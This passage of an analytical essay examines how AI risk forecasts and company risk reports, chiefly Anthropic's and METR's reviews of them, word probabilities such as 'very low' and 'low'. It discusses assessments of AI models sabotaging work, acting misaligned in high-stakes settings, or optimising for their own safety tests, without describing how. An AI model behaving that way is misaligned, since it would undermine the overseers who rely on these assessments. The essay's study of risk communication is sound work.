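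The percentage increases in superforecasters' error look large partly because their original errors were so small. If a forecaster gives a 2 per cent chance to something that does not happen, the Brier score is 0.0004. Rounding that forecast to 25 per cent, the midpoint of the lower of two categories, raises the score to 0.0625, more than 150 times as large. A few questions like this can dominate an average. On the median question, superforecasters' error rose by 1.7 per cent when forecasts were rounded to the seven official terms and by 142 per cent when they were rounded to two categories.

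The calculation also assumes that every reader translates a word back into the right midpoint. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, only 59 per cent of best estimates even fell inside the official range when the text gave only the word. Friedman and colleagues therefore measured only what a forecaster loses by choosing a word, and misreading adds to that loss.

Rounding sometimes improved accuracy. Replacing forecasts below about 14 per cent with the midpoint of the lowest of seven equal categories increased superforecasters' error on the median question by 32 per cent. For forecasters as a whole, the same change reduced the median error by 0.5 per cent, or by 7.5 per cent under a different scoring rule that punishes confident mistakes more heavily. Many had apparently given numbers that were too extreme, and rounding made their forecasts less extreme. Risk reports deal mostly in low probabilities,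 so their readers face the same problem. An evaluator who writes "0.5 per cent" may be conveying real information or just overconfidence, and readers can tell which only from a record of past forecasts.

Friedman and colleagues estimated how many equal categories each forecaster could use before finer distinctions stopped adding detectable accuracy. The average for superforecasters was 11.3. An hour of randomly assigned training in probabilistic reasoning raised the number by about two-thirds of a category, and working in a team raised it by about half a category. Numeracy and education made no detectable difference once the analysis accounted for forecasting skill.

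However, the project never randomly assigned some forecasters to answer in words, so its data cannot show whether people think differently when they have to pick a word. Its questions were also much easier to learn from than questions about AI catastrophes, because forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before a question closed and then found out whether they had been right.

### Panels that answer in numbers

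Researchers who survey experts about AI risk usually ask for numbers from the start. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from a panel that includes AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 they estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years. The institute asked them to consider two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median answers from the experts were:

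| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That fits the figures for 2050 and 2100, but the 2030 figure rises more than twelvefold. Using the IPCC's vocabulary, the experts could have called both 2030 figures "exceptionally unlikely", which would have hidden the increase.

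A precise probability is useful only if people know which event it refers to. The median expert on the panel gave a 50 per cent chance that the American, British or European authorities would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not count as a restriction on initial release, because Anthropic had already released the models. Someone who remembered only "50 per cent chance of a government restriction" would probably have thought the predicted event had happened.

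An earlier question to the same panel caused more serious confusion. The institute had reported that experts gave a 23 per cent chance to the rapid scenario, but the question had asked what share of the panel would later choose that scenario as the closest match to reality. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, argued that many respondents had probably misunderstood the question, which was long and complicated. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, the institute then corrected the wording of its report but maintained that the major findings were unaffected.

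The two questions can have very different answers. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 23 per cent chance that progress will be so rapid that everyone on the panel chooses the rapid scenario, and that otherwise nobody will choose it. Another thinks rapid progress is almost impossible but expects 23 per cent of the panel to choose that scenario anyway. Both would answer 23 per cent to the institute's question, but only the first thinks the chance of rapid progress is 23 per cent.

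A second large survey combined numbers with words. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk between September and November 2025. They used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

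To rate severity, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". The probabilities were numerical, but the levels had verbal names with written definitions. "Substantial" physical harm, for instance, meant between 1 and 99 casualties, and "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths or a threat to humanity's existence. The experts also rated how vulnerable different groups were and how much responsibility they had, using scales made up only of words, such as "minimally", "moderately" and "highly".

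In a pilot with six experts, Saeri and colleagues set the lower limit for catastrophic financial loss at $10 billion, but some existing harms exceeded that every year. They raised the limit to $100 billion, which left no level for losses between the two figures. An expert who expected a $50 billion loss had to choose between two levels that both excluded it.

Delphi surveys should bring experts closer together, but it is hard to judge how far this one did. Saeri and colleagues counted a verbal rating as a consensus if at least 90 per cent of answers fell within one point of the median and enough of them matched it exactly. This measures how closely the answers agreed, not how much they moved between rounds. Of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81 per cent met the test, compared with 14 per cent of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Part of this difference comes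 from the scale. When the median is the highest option, at least half of the answers must match it, so the exact-match condition is much easier to meet.

Saeri and colleagues did not set a test for consensus on the severity estimates, and they report that experts still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. Even if the experts had converged, they might have been deferring to the majority rather than correcting mistakes.

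The two surveys also seem to conflict. The median expert on the institute's panel gave a 62 per cent chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Experts gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it occurred, would come by 2031. Multiplying these figures gives about a 15 per cent chance by 2031. In the Delphi survey, the average estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2030 from weapons and cyberattacks alone was 21 per cent, even though its threshold for deaths was a million rather than 50.

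Several differences could explain this, and they mean the two percentages aren't directly comparable. Saeri and colleagues also counted outcomes such as a global collapse of democracy, which need not kill anyone. They reported averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the institute reported medians. Their experts also rated only the risks they specialised in, and people may specialise in a risk because it worries them.

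Neither survey says much about laboratory staff. Only nine of the Delphi experts worked for a leading AI company.

### Estimating a risk one step at a time

Instead of asking for the chance of a catastrophe directly, researchers can ask about the events that would have to lead to it. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a way of doing this in six steps:

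1. Choose scenarios, such as a criminal group attacking a hospital with ransomware.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that experts can estimate. These are the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success at each stage and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose measurements of AI ability, usually scores on benchmark tests, that bear on each quantity.
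5. Ask experts how each quantity would change with an AI model of a given ability.
6. Combine the answers into an estimate of the total risk.

Step 5 contains the main questions for experts. In one, an expert imagines a language model that succeeds at a particular benchmark coding task more than nine times in ten but usually fails at harder ones. The expert then estimates the chance that a criminal group with full access to the model could write a certain kind of malware.

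Each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible probabilities, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. An expert might give a range of 20 to 60 per cent, a best guess of 35 per cent and a confidence level of 80 per cent. The experts then discuss their reasons and answer again. They repeat this for about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty, which shows how the risk should grow as models improve. Asking for a range and a confidence level also separates how likely the experts think success is from how sure they are of their estimate.

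Some invented figures show how the answers combine. Suppose 20 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year. An attack succeeds if the group gets into a network (50 per cent), writes working malware (35 per cent with the AI model) and avoids detection (40 per cent). Each probability assumes that the previous stage has succeeded. The chance that an attempt succeeds is 0.5 × 0.35 × 0.4, or 7 per cent, so 200 attempts should produce 14 successful attacks. If each causes $5 million in damage, the expected loss is $70 million a year. Without AI, if the chance of writing the malware is 10 per cent, the expected loss is $20 million, so the model adds $50 million a year.

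The expert was unsure about the malware. The lower limit of 20 per cent would put the total loss at $40 million, and the upper limit of 60 per cent would put it at $120 million. To account for this uncertainty, Murray and colleagues have a computer draw a value for every quantity from the experts' ranges, calculate the loss, and repeat this many times. This produces a range of possible losses, with a probability for each part of the range.

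They also discuss whether breaking a question into parts improves the answer. An expert may find a narrow question easier because there are fewer factors to weigh at once. The separate answers also show which stage contributes most to the risk, and so where a safeguard would help most. If two experts disagree about the total, they can find the stage they disagree about.

On the other hand, someone asked directly whether an attack would succeed can draw on knowledge of how such attacks usually turn out, including by routes that nobody has listed. A model built from parts includes only the routes its builders thought of. If two listed routes each have an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 19 per cent, but another such route would raise it to 27 per cent. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that, for simplicity, they left out the allowance risk modellers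 normally add for missing routes.

Small errors can also build up when the estimates for each stage are multiplied. An expert who puts each of six stages at 80 per cent instead of 90 lowers the estimated chance of overall success from 53 to 26 per cent. If experts imagine different methods of attack when they estimate different stages, the product may not describe any attack that could happen.

Murray and colleagues compromise by splitting a question until an expert can answer it, but leaving it whole if good data exist on the overall result. This is sensible for cybercrime, where past attacks provide such data. It offers less guidance for a catastrophe without precedent, because there is no record to inform a direct estimate or to check a detailed model against. One model can also require up to a month of part-time work from each expert, while an evaluation team may have only a few weeks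 between finishing its tests and publishing its report.

### A survey of Anthropic's staff

AI companies also collect judgements from their own employees. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research in important fields. The model had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

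METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, criticised the survey in its May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 49 per cent would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was 0.1 per cent, so, as METR points out, the answers were compatible with any probability from 0 to 50 per cent.

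The option defined "unlikely" with an inline number, so it was not vague. But even if all 16 people had read it the same way, the survey would not have distinguished a moderate risk from a negligible one. METR recommended adding a choice such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people enter any percentage.

METR also thought the survey's wording might have encouraged reassuring answers. Employees read in the survey that the company would use it to help rule the higher risk level in or out, and the crucial question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered the wording and the small number of respondents minor problems. It had stronger doubts about whether employees can judge such things, because software developers in its earlier experiments had misjudged how AI affected their work.

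Five of the 16 initially chose an answer that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, although it had only summaries of the conversations. But following up only the worrying answers can bias the result even if everyone is honest. Suppose three people mistakenly choose an answer that is too high and three others choose one that is too low. If the company checks only the high answers, it will correct only the first three mistakes.

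One of the five participants never directly answered whether the model met the threshold, but Anthropic wrote that none of them believed it did. In its original review, METR objected that this counted a missing response as a negative one. Anthropic was expected to correct the statement, and METR dropped the objection from an updated version of the review.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence other than the survey, including METR's own tests and months of public use without credible reports of automated research. The survey's faults therefore do not show that the conclusion was wrong. METR's review was not fully independent, since Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though Anthropic removed nothing from it.

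### Do the numbers have any basis?

Some critics think that nobody can put a meaningful probability on an AI catastrophe, however good the survey. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published by AI as Normal Technology. They consider three ways to justify a probability. Insurers can use past accidents, but human extinction caused by AI has no comparable past cases. Astronomers can calculate the danger from asteroids using physics and records of smaller impacts, but no similar theory covers AI. That leaves personal judgement, which they describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

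In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 per cent. Few people changed their minds, and their written reasons contained speculation rather than quantitative models.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record on other questions, which might otherwise show whose estimate to trust, cannot reveal a tendency to exaggerate rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, while the other never reports less than 1 per cent. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the first would have the better Brier score.

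That figure depends heavily on how they set up the comparison. The two forecasters predict different events, most of them much more likely than 1 per cent, so luck affects their scores far more than the small difference in skill. If both predict the same events, with true probabilities spread evenly below 1 per cent, a similar calculation gives roughly 800 forecasts. Large exaggerations are even easier to detect. If someone gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 300 unrelated events, at least one should happen about 95 per cent of the time, so if none happened, that would suggest the estimates were too high.

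A test like that could expose a general habit of exaggerating rare risks, but it could not show that a forecaster who does well on floods and bank failures also understands AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about the lack of comparable cases therefore stands. They oppose using these numbers to justify public policy, because policy limits people's freedom and so needs reasons that others can examine, but they accept that forecasts may help companies make private decisions. A company's risk report falls somewhere between the two, because regulators and the public may also rely on it.

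The objection also applies to words. An evaluator with no basis for saying "0.1 per cent" has no better basis for saying "very low". Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people tend to trust a number more than a verbal estimate, so the number may do more harm if it is a guess. But a number is easier to check. Murray and colleagues, who were not replying to them, give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage. If yearly losses hardly change, the modellers have good reason to review their assumptions. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong.

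Reviewers can sometimes find mistakes before any losses occur. Murray and colleagues sent one of their cybersecurity experts twelve probabilities to review, after secretly changing three of them and the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. The test involved only one person, and the false reasons may have been easier to spot than the false numbers, but it shows how stating a probability lets others check it.

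Some forecasts about AI will be easy to check. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that the figure for 2031 would be $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The FBI's data should eventually show whether either estimate was close, but will be little help in judging whether the same experts were right to put the chance of a global catastrophe at 1 per cent.

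## How AI risk reports word their conclusions

The experts on these panels answered in percentages. AI companies mostly use words to describe the danger from their own systems, and Anthropic has now published enough of these assessments for readers to compare their wording.

### From "very low" to "low"

In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on *sabotage risk*, the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) described this risk as "very low, but not completely negligible" in the summary and "very low but not negligible" in the introduction. On the accompanying web page, Bowman and colleagues wrote "not fully negligible". The three phrases presumably mean the same thing, but a close reader could take "not completely negligible" to mean a slightly smaller risk than "not negligible".

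Anthropic also said it gave no figure because it did not think anyone understood the routes to catastrophe well enough for its staff to agree on "a precise probabilistic estimate of risk". That is a fair reason not to print a single percentage, but Anthropic could still have printed the range of its staff's estimates. Writing "very low" does not remove the disagreement either. As with Kent's "serious possibility", people whose estimates differed by a factor of a hundred could all have accepted the phrase.

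The pilot did keep likelihood apart from confidence. Anthropic called the risk very low and added that it was "reasonably confident" in the assessment.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 rated four kinds of risk in the same style. In April the company assessed a new model in *Alignment Risk Update: Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), and in August it published a second *Risk Report* (2026).

| Date | Risk | Anthropic's rating |
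|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Automated research and development | Very low |
| February 2026 | Known types of chemical and biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty |
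| April 2026 | Misalignment in Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low |

(*Misalignment* here means, roughly, that a model behaves in ways that are unethical or contrary to its developer's intentions.)

The February ratings are hard to put in order. Anthropic called two of the risks "very low but not negligible" but left out "not negligible" for automated research. It may have thought that risk was negligible, or it may just have omitted a cautious phrase. Right after these ratings, the company wrote that risks were "low for each of our priority threat models", although it had rated three of the four "very low". It was using "low" to include "very low", much as the IPCC's "unlikely" includes "very unlikely".

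In June, Anthropic treated "low" and "very low" as different when it corrected the summary of a document about two newer models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The summary had called their alignment risk "low", and Anthropic changed this to "very low" to match the main text. By August, Anthropic had moved from "very low" to "low", which Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported as an increase in the company's estimate. A reader who sees "low" therefore has to work out whether Anthropic is using it to include "very low" or to mean that the risk is no longer very low.

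The April rating shows a different difficulty. Anthropic thought the risk had risen, but not by enough to change the label, so it added that the risk was "higher than for previous models." That phrase gives the direction of the change but not its size. It would fit an increase from 1 in 100,000 to either 1 in 50,000 or 1 in 200.

The event that Anthropic was rating also changed. In February it counted "innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations among the possible causes of sabotage, but in April it excluded "honest mistakes", and according to thezvi the August report excludes them too. Leaving out a cause should lower the probability. But the April report covers "significantly harmful outcomes", which seems broader than the "catastrophic outcomes" of the earlier reports, and a broader outcome should have a higher probability. Anthropic also examined different numbers of specific routes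 to harm, with nine in the pilot, eight in February, six in April and eight in August. A reader who treats the labels as repeated measurements of one risk could therefore misjudge how much it has changed.

### Which words have definitions

Anthropic (2026) introduced these reports in February 2026 and promised that they would "quantify risk across all our deployed models". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists what each report must contain, including an analysis of the risk that remains after safeguards and an assessment of overall risk. The list does not include a scale of risk levels or a requirement to give numbers.

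The policy is much more exact about what AI systems can do. One threshold is that Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Another is a doubling of the rate of AI progress. In the company's example, if an ordinary year's progress is equivalent to multiplying computing power by 9, doubling the rate would fit two years' progress into one, equivalent to multiplying it by 81 (9 × 9).

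Anthropic clarified its definition of doubling after readers pointed out a problem. The February version of the policy described two years of progress compressed into one, which some readers might have taken to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April the company specified that it meant progress in the abilities of AI systems. The company could clarify "very low" in the same way.

A clearer scale would matter for Anthropic's own procedures. The company must publish extra analysis if it judges that AI systems like its own impose a "high" level of risk across the industry and it defends going ahead partly by arguing that it adds little to the danger from other companies' systems. When that argument plays a major role in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report, which the chief executive and one other officer can normally approve alone. Two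 executives who agree that the risk is 3 per cent could still disagree about whether that is "high", and so about whether these rules apply.

The February report gives a number for one of its phrases. Anthropic prioritised scenarios in which AI models could cause a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a catastrophe, and a footnote gives the example of a proportional increase of 50 per cent or more. The number of percentage points this adds depends on the starting probability. A 50 per cent increase raises a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe to 3 per cent, adding one percentage point, but it raises a 0.2 per cent chance to 0.3 per cent, adding only a tenth of a point.

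This footnote also affects what "very low" could mean, because the report rates the risk that AI models will make a later catastrophe more likely, not the chance of the catastrophe itself. Suppose "very low" means a 1 per cent chance that sabotage raises the probability of catastrophe from 2 to 3 per cent. The extra chance of catastrophe is then 1 per cent of one percentage point, or 1 in 10,000. A reader who took the 1 per cent as the extra chance of catastrophe would overestimate it by a factor of 100.

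Anthropic does not define "catastrophic risk" numerically either. It wrote that it uses the term in its "plain meaning", and gave existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. It deals separately with laws that set specific thresholds, such as California's SB 53.

Anthropic helped its readers somewhat by describing two situations and how probable serious harm would be in each. It would consider harm "very unlikely" if AI models could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people closely reviewed their work, and "highly plausible" if the models routinely did important technical work with very little human oversight. Like Cicchini's ranking of the legal standards, these examples put the probabilities in order without showing how far apart they are, and "plausible" suggests that something could happen more than how often it would. In April the company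 described the same two situations but replaced "highly plausible" with "higher", so readers no longer had even a rough description of the probability in the more dangerous situation.

The August report includes a section of definitions. According to thezvi, it covers terms such as "known", "severe", "pervasive" and "high-stakes" misalignment. He welcomed the section but did not think anyone had a strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium" risk, so he expected the conclusion to be "kind of vibey".

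Adopting the IPCC's vocabulary as the field's standard, as an AI researcher proposed in 2024, would solve only part of this problem. The August report describes severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic does not know about as "very unlikely". That phrase means a chance of 0 to 10 per cent in the IPCC's table and 5 to 20 per cent in the American intelligence table, but Anthropic may have meant a much smaller figure. Neither table includes the report's terms "somewhat unlikely" and "somewhat likely", or covers "low" as a rating of expected harm.

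### Multiplying verbal ratings

Anthropic's August argument divides misalignment into three kinds. Some misalignment is already known. The rest is unknown, and could be *pervasive*, appearing across a wide range of situations, or *context-dependent*, appearing only in narrow circumstances. For each kind, the company multiplies the three factors from its definition of risk:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

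The total is the sum of the three products. Anthropic did not put numbers into this formula. Its main claims about the different parts use these words:

| Kind of misalignment | Occurrence and harm | Effect of safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is "low" | "Likely to be mitigated" |
| Unknown and pervasive | "Very unlikely" | "Somewhat likely to be mitigated" |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is "low" | "Likely to be mitigated" |

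thezvi calls the formula an accounting identity. It is true by definition, but he doubts that it is a useful way to think about the problem when nobody knows how to measure the parts. With numerical estimates, as in Murray and colleagues' method, two people who disagree about the total can at least find the part they disagree about. With verbal ratings they may not find it, because both could accept every word in the table and still reach very different totals.

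In an example with invented numbers, a problem has a "low" probability of occurring, and safeguards fail to prevent a "low" share of the harm. If "low" means 10 per cent, multiplying the two gives 1 per cent. If it means 1 per cent, the result is 0.01 per cent. If the problem would kill a million people without safeguards, the expected number of deaths is 10,000 on the first reading and 100 on the second. A tenfold difference in how readers interpret "low" therefore produces a hundredfold difference in the result, and it would produce a thousandfold difference if three such estimates were multiplied.

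Misreadings of words like "low" are less likely than other errors to cancel when people multiply several estimates, because a reader who takes "low" to mean 10 per cent the first time will probably do so again. Kucharski's quiz suggested that many people have settled ideas of what such words mean. If a reader is consistent, a typical tenfold gap grows to a hundredfold after multiplying two estimates, compared with about 26-fold if the reader's interpretations were unrelated.

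The claims about safeguards make little difference to the total. In the American intelligence table, "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent. If safeguards are that likely to prevent all of the harm, 20 to 45 per cent of the expected harm remains, a reduction by a factor of 2 to 5. In the IPCC's table, "likely" means at least 66 per cent, which would leave up to 34 per cent of the expected harm. For the total to be "very low", the other two factors must therefore account for most of the reduction, unless Anthropic means something much stronger by "likely".

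"Mitigated" is also ambiguous, because it can mean "prevented" or just "reduced". If safeguards have an 80 per cent chance of halving a harm and otherwise do nothing, a writer could truthfully call the harm "likely to be mitigated", even though 60 per cent of the expected harm would remain.

The word "low" is also unclear when it describes expected harm without a unit or a comparison. A 1 per cent chance of an event that kills a million people has an expected toll of 10,000 deaths, which is low compared with a million but very high compared with the toll of most industrial accidents.

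### Adding up small risks

Verbal probabilities are also hard to add. If "very low" means below 1 per cent, three risks could each be very low and still come to almost 3 per cent together. The pilot report considered nine routes to catastrophe. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that each route contributed little expected risk, and that low contributions from all nine would indicate a low overall risk. This is reasonable if each contribution is tiny, but if each route had an independent 0.9 per cent chance of leading to harm, the chance that at least one did would be almost 8 per cent.

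A similar difficulty arises when the same phrase describes the risk from one company and the risk from the whole industry. For each kind of risk, Anthropic's February report was meant to cover both the danger that the company adds and the danger if every AI developer had similar models and practices. METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low in both senses. Yet if ten developers each had an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them did would be about 9.6 per cent. "Very low" can be right for both only if the risk from each company is small enough that the combined risk is also very low.

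Several weak reasons for thinking something unlikely can together make a strong one. Anthropic supports its claim that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" with four narrower claims. It concludes that such misalignment is "unlikely" from its experience with earlier models, and separately from its own alignment tests. Two arguments about training each lead it to the weaker conclusion that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

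Several arguments that each make misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" can together make it "very unlikely", as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a person starts at odds of 1 to 1. An argument that would alone make misalignment "unlikely", at 30 per cent, multiplies the odds by 3/7. One that would alone make it "somewhat unlikely", at 40 per cent, multiplies them by 4/6. Two arguments of each strength give odds of 3/7 × 3/7 × 4/6 × 4/6, or about 0.08 to 1, which is a probability of 7.5 per cent. Both the IPCC and American intelligence analysts would call that "very unlikely".

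The calculation assumes the four arguments are independent. If they all rest on the same assumption, they count as little more than one argument, and the probability could stay close to 30 per cent. According to thezvi, Anthropic accepts that many of its claims would fail if its models had stronger hidden abilities than it believes, so the arguments overlap to some extent. Readers cannot tell from the ratings alone how much Anthropic allowed for this overlap.

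### A label that rose because of uncertainty

According to thezvi, Anthropic raised the August rating to allow for its uncertainty, though it still thought that its arguments "likely" supported "very low". Axios reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. These accounts are compatible, since incidents can make a company less sure of its reasoning. But incidents can also be a different kind of reason to change the label, if they show directly that a risk is greater than the company had thought.

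Greater uncertainty can justify a higher probability estimate. Suppose a company has an argument that the risk is 0.1 per cent, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the argument is flawed. If it is flawed, the risk is 5 per cent. The company's overall estimate should be 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.6 per cent. If some incidents then raise the chance of a flaw to 30 per cent, the estimate becomes 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 5%, or about 1.6 per cent. If "very low" means below 1 per cent, the company should stop using that label, even though the risk would still be 0.1 per cent if the original argument were sound.

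It was reasonable for Anthropic to account for its uncertainty, but readers cannot tell from the label "low" what the company should do next. A company with solid evidence of a 1.6 per cent risk should probably improve its safeguards, while one that doubts its own argument should first check whether the argument is flawed. In the pilot and in one of the February ratings ("low risk, but with substantial uncertainty"), Anthropic described the level of risk and its confidence separately. Readers could learn more from that wording than from "low" alone.

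thezvi also points out that the total could hardly have been "very low" in any case. Another of Anthropic's claims is that the risk from misalignment that someone deliberately builds into a model is "low", and a total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. The company might reply that it treats deliberate misalignment separately and that its rating covers only misalignment that arises by accident. In that case "low" for the accidental kind and "low" for the deliberate kind would still have to be combined, and readers do not know whether the sum would also be "low".

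Anthropic published the August report on the 14th, and it covers events up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. thezvi writes that a later part of the report also retroactively changes a February rating from "very low" to "low". A correction like this means the earlier report was mistaken, and readers might want to know what else it got wrong. If the risk had instead risen from "very low" to "low", the earlier report may have been right at the time. The new rating is "low" in either case, so a company that changes a rating needs to explain whether it is correcting a mistake or reporting an increase.

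### What a reviewer agrees to

It is not always clear what an outside reviewer has agreed to, though its agreement with a rating might reassure readers. In the summary of its 2025 review, METR agreed with Anthropic that sabotage risk was "low". In its table of conclusions, it agreed that the contribution to catastrophic risk was "very low". After the tables it called the risk "very low" again, and in the next paragraph it gave the pilot's key conclusion as "sabotage risk is low".

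The simplest explanation is that METR used "low" to include "very low", as Anthropic did in its February summary, in which case METR did not contradict itself. But someone who reads only the summary, and knows that Anthropic later treated a change from "very low" to "low" as an increase, could think METR had rated the risk higher than Anthropic had.

METR defined the terms for its criticisms more carefully. A "minor" issue was very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A "significant" issue created meaningful uncertainty about a claim without affecting the key conclusion, and a "critical" issue was likely to affect that conclusion. The final review listed nine minor issues and three significant ones.

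But these definitions depend on what the key conclusion means. Suppose a company puts a risk at 0.1 per cent, a reviewer puts it at 0.8 per cent, and both call it "very low". If the phrase means anything below 1 per cent, the reviewer can record agreement despite the eightfold difference. If it means below 0.5 per cent, the same disagreement is critical. Unless the report defines the phrase, neither the reviewer nor the reader can be sure how serious an objection must be to change the verdict.

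In its 2026 review of the section on automated research, METR came closer to giving a number. It described the "<1% chance" answer that it wanted added to Anthropic's staff survey as "closer to representing 'very low'". This does not define "very low" for the whole report, because the survey question was about whether an AI model could soon replace a junior researcher, while the report rated the risk of a catastrophe. A model could do the researcher's job without a catastrophe following, so the risk of catastrophe should be smaller than the probability given in the survey.

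METR argued that Anthropic needed to show a very low chance of automation in each relevant field before it could call the overall risk very low. The overall risk could also be very low if automation were unlikely to lead to catastrophe. For example, a 20 per cent chance of automation and a 2 per cent chance that automation would lead to catastrophe would give an overall risk of 0.4 per cent. METR's demand makes sense because Anthropic based its case on what its models could not do and had not argued that automation would be fairly safe.

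The same review shows that a reviewer can agree with a rating without accepting the case for it. In its table, METR wrote that it was "uncertain" whether Anthropic's evidence about its models' abilities was enough to consider the risk "low", but on the next line it agreed that the risk was "very low". METR based its agreement largely on other evidence, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on what Anthropic presented in its original report.

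METR's staff also reviewed the August section on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing. METR made minor changes to wording and clarity but did not change its conclusions. Such reviewers can judge whether an argument is sound and whether the conclusion follows from it. But if the conclusion expresses the risk as a word rather than a number, each reviewer has to decide how much risk the word allows.

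Disagreement about a label is just as hard to interpret. thezvi wrote that he would be inclined to call the August risk "medium", one step above Anthropic's "low". He may think a catastrophe is more probable than the company does, since he found several of its arguments weak. He may also have a stricter standard for "low". If he and Anthropic both put the risk at 3 per cent, they disagree only about vocabulary, and more evidence about the company's models would not settle the matter. Such evidence would help if he puts the risk at 10 per cent and the company puts it at 1.

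### Reports with no overall rating

Some developers avoid these problems by giving no overall rating, but readers must then combine the evidence themselves. In *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research considers Meta's report on the model Muse Spark notably better than xAI's document on Grok 4.1 and OpenAI's on GPT-5.5, because Meta combined its evidence into an overall assessment of the risk of losing control of the model. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI published substantially more evidence about that risk than xAI did.

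When a report presents evidence without a conclusion, readers have no conclusion to misread, but they have to weigh the evidence themselves, which is the developer's job. Two readers may weigh it differently and never find out, because they have no shared conclusion to argue about. Even a vague rating is better than none in this respect. Reviewers and bloggers were able to challenge Anthropic's "low" because the company had committed to that word.

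Redwood Research also doubted that the overall risk assessment in Anthropic's April report properly allowed for the danger that misalignment might spread while a model is in use. It largely agreed with Anthropic's analysis of this danger, but the report's later sections, including the overall assessment, did not mention it. If Anthropic had estimated this danger at 0.2 per cent and the total risk at 0.1 per cent, readers could have seen that the total did not fully include it. Because the report described the total as "very low, but higher than for previous models", they could not check whether it did.

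## Language models as readers of probability words

AI models now help to write and check the documents that describe their own risks. According to thezvi, Anthropic's August 2026 report includes an official review by Claude, which raised the concern that developers who know what their safety tests measure may end up optimising for the tests. thezvi also used Claude Opus to help edit his commentary, and took one finding more seriously after the model pointed out a problem with it. Anthropic's report is 186 pages long, so many people will probably read only a model's summary. If models interpret "low" or "very unlikely" as different probabilities than people do, a reader could misunderstand a rating without the reader or the writer noticing.

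### Nineteen models and eleven phrases

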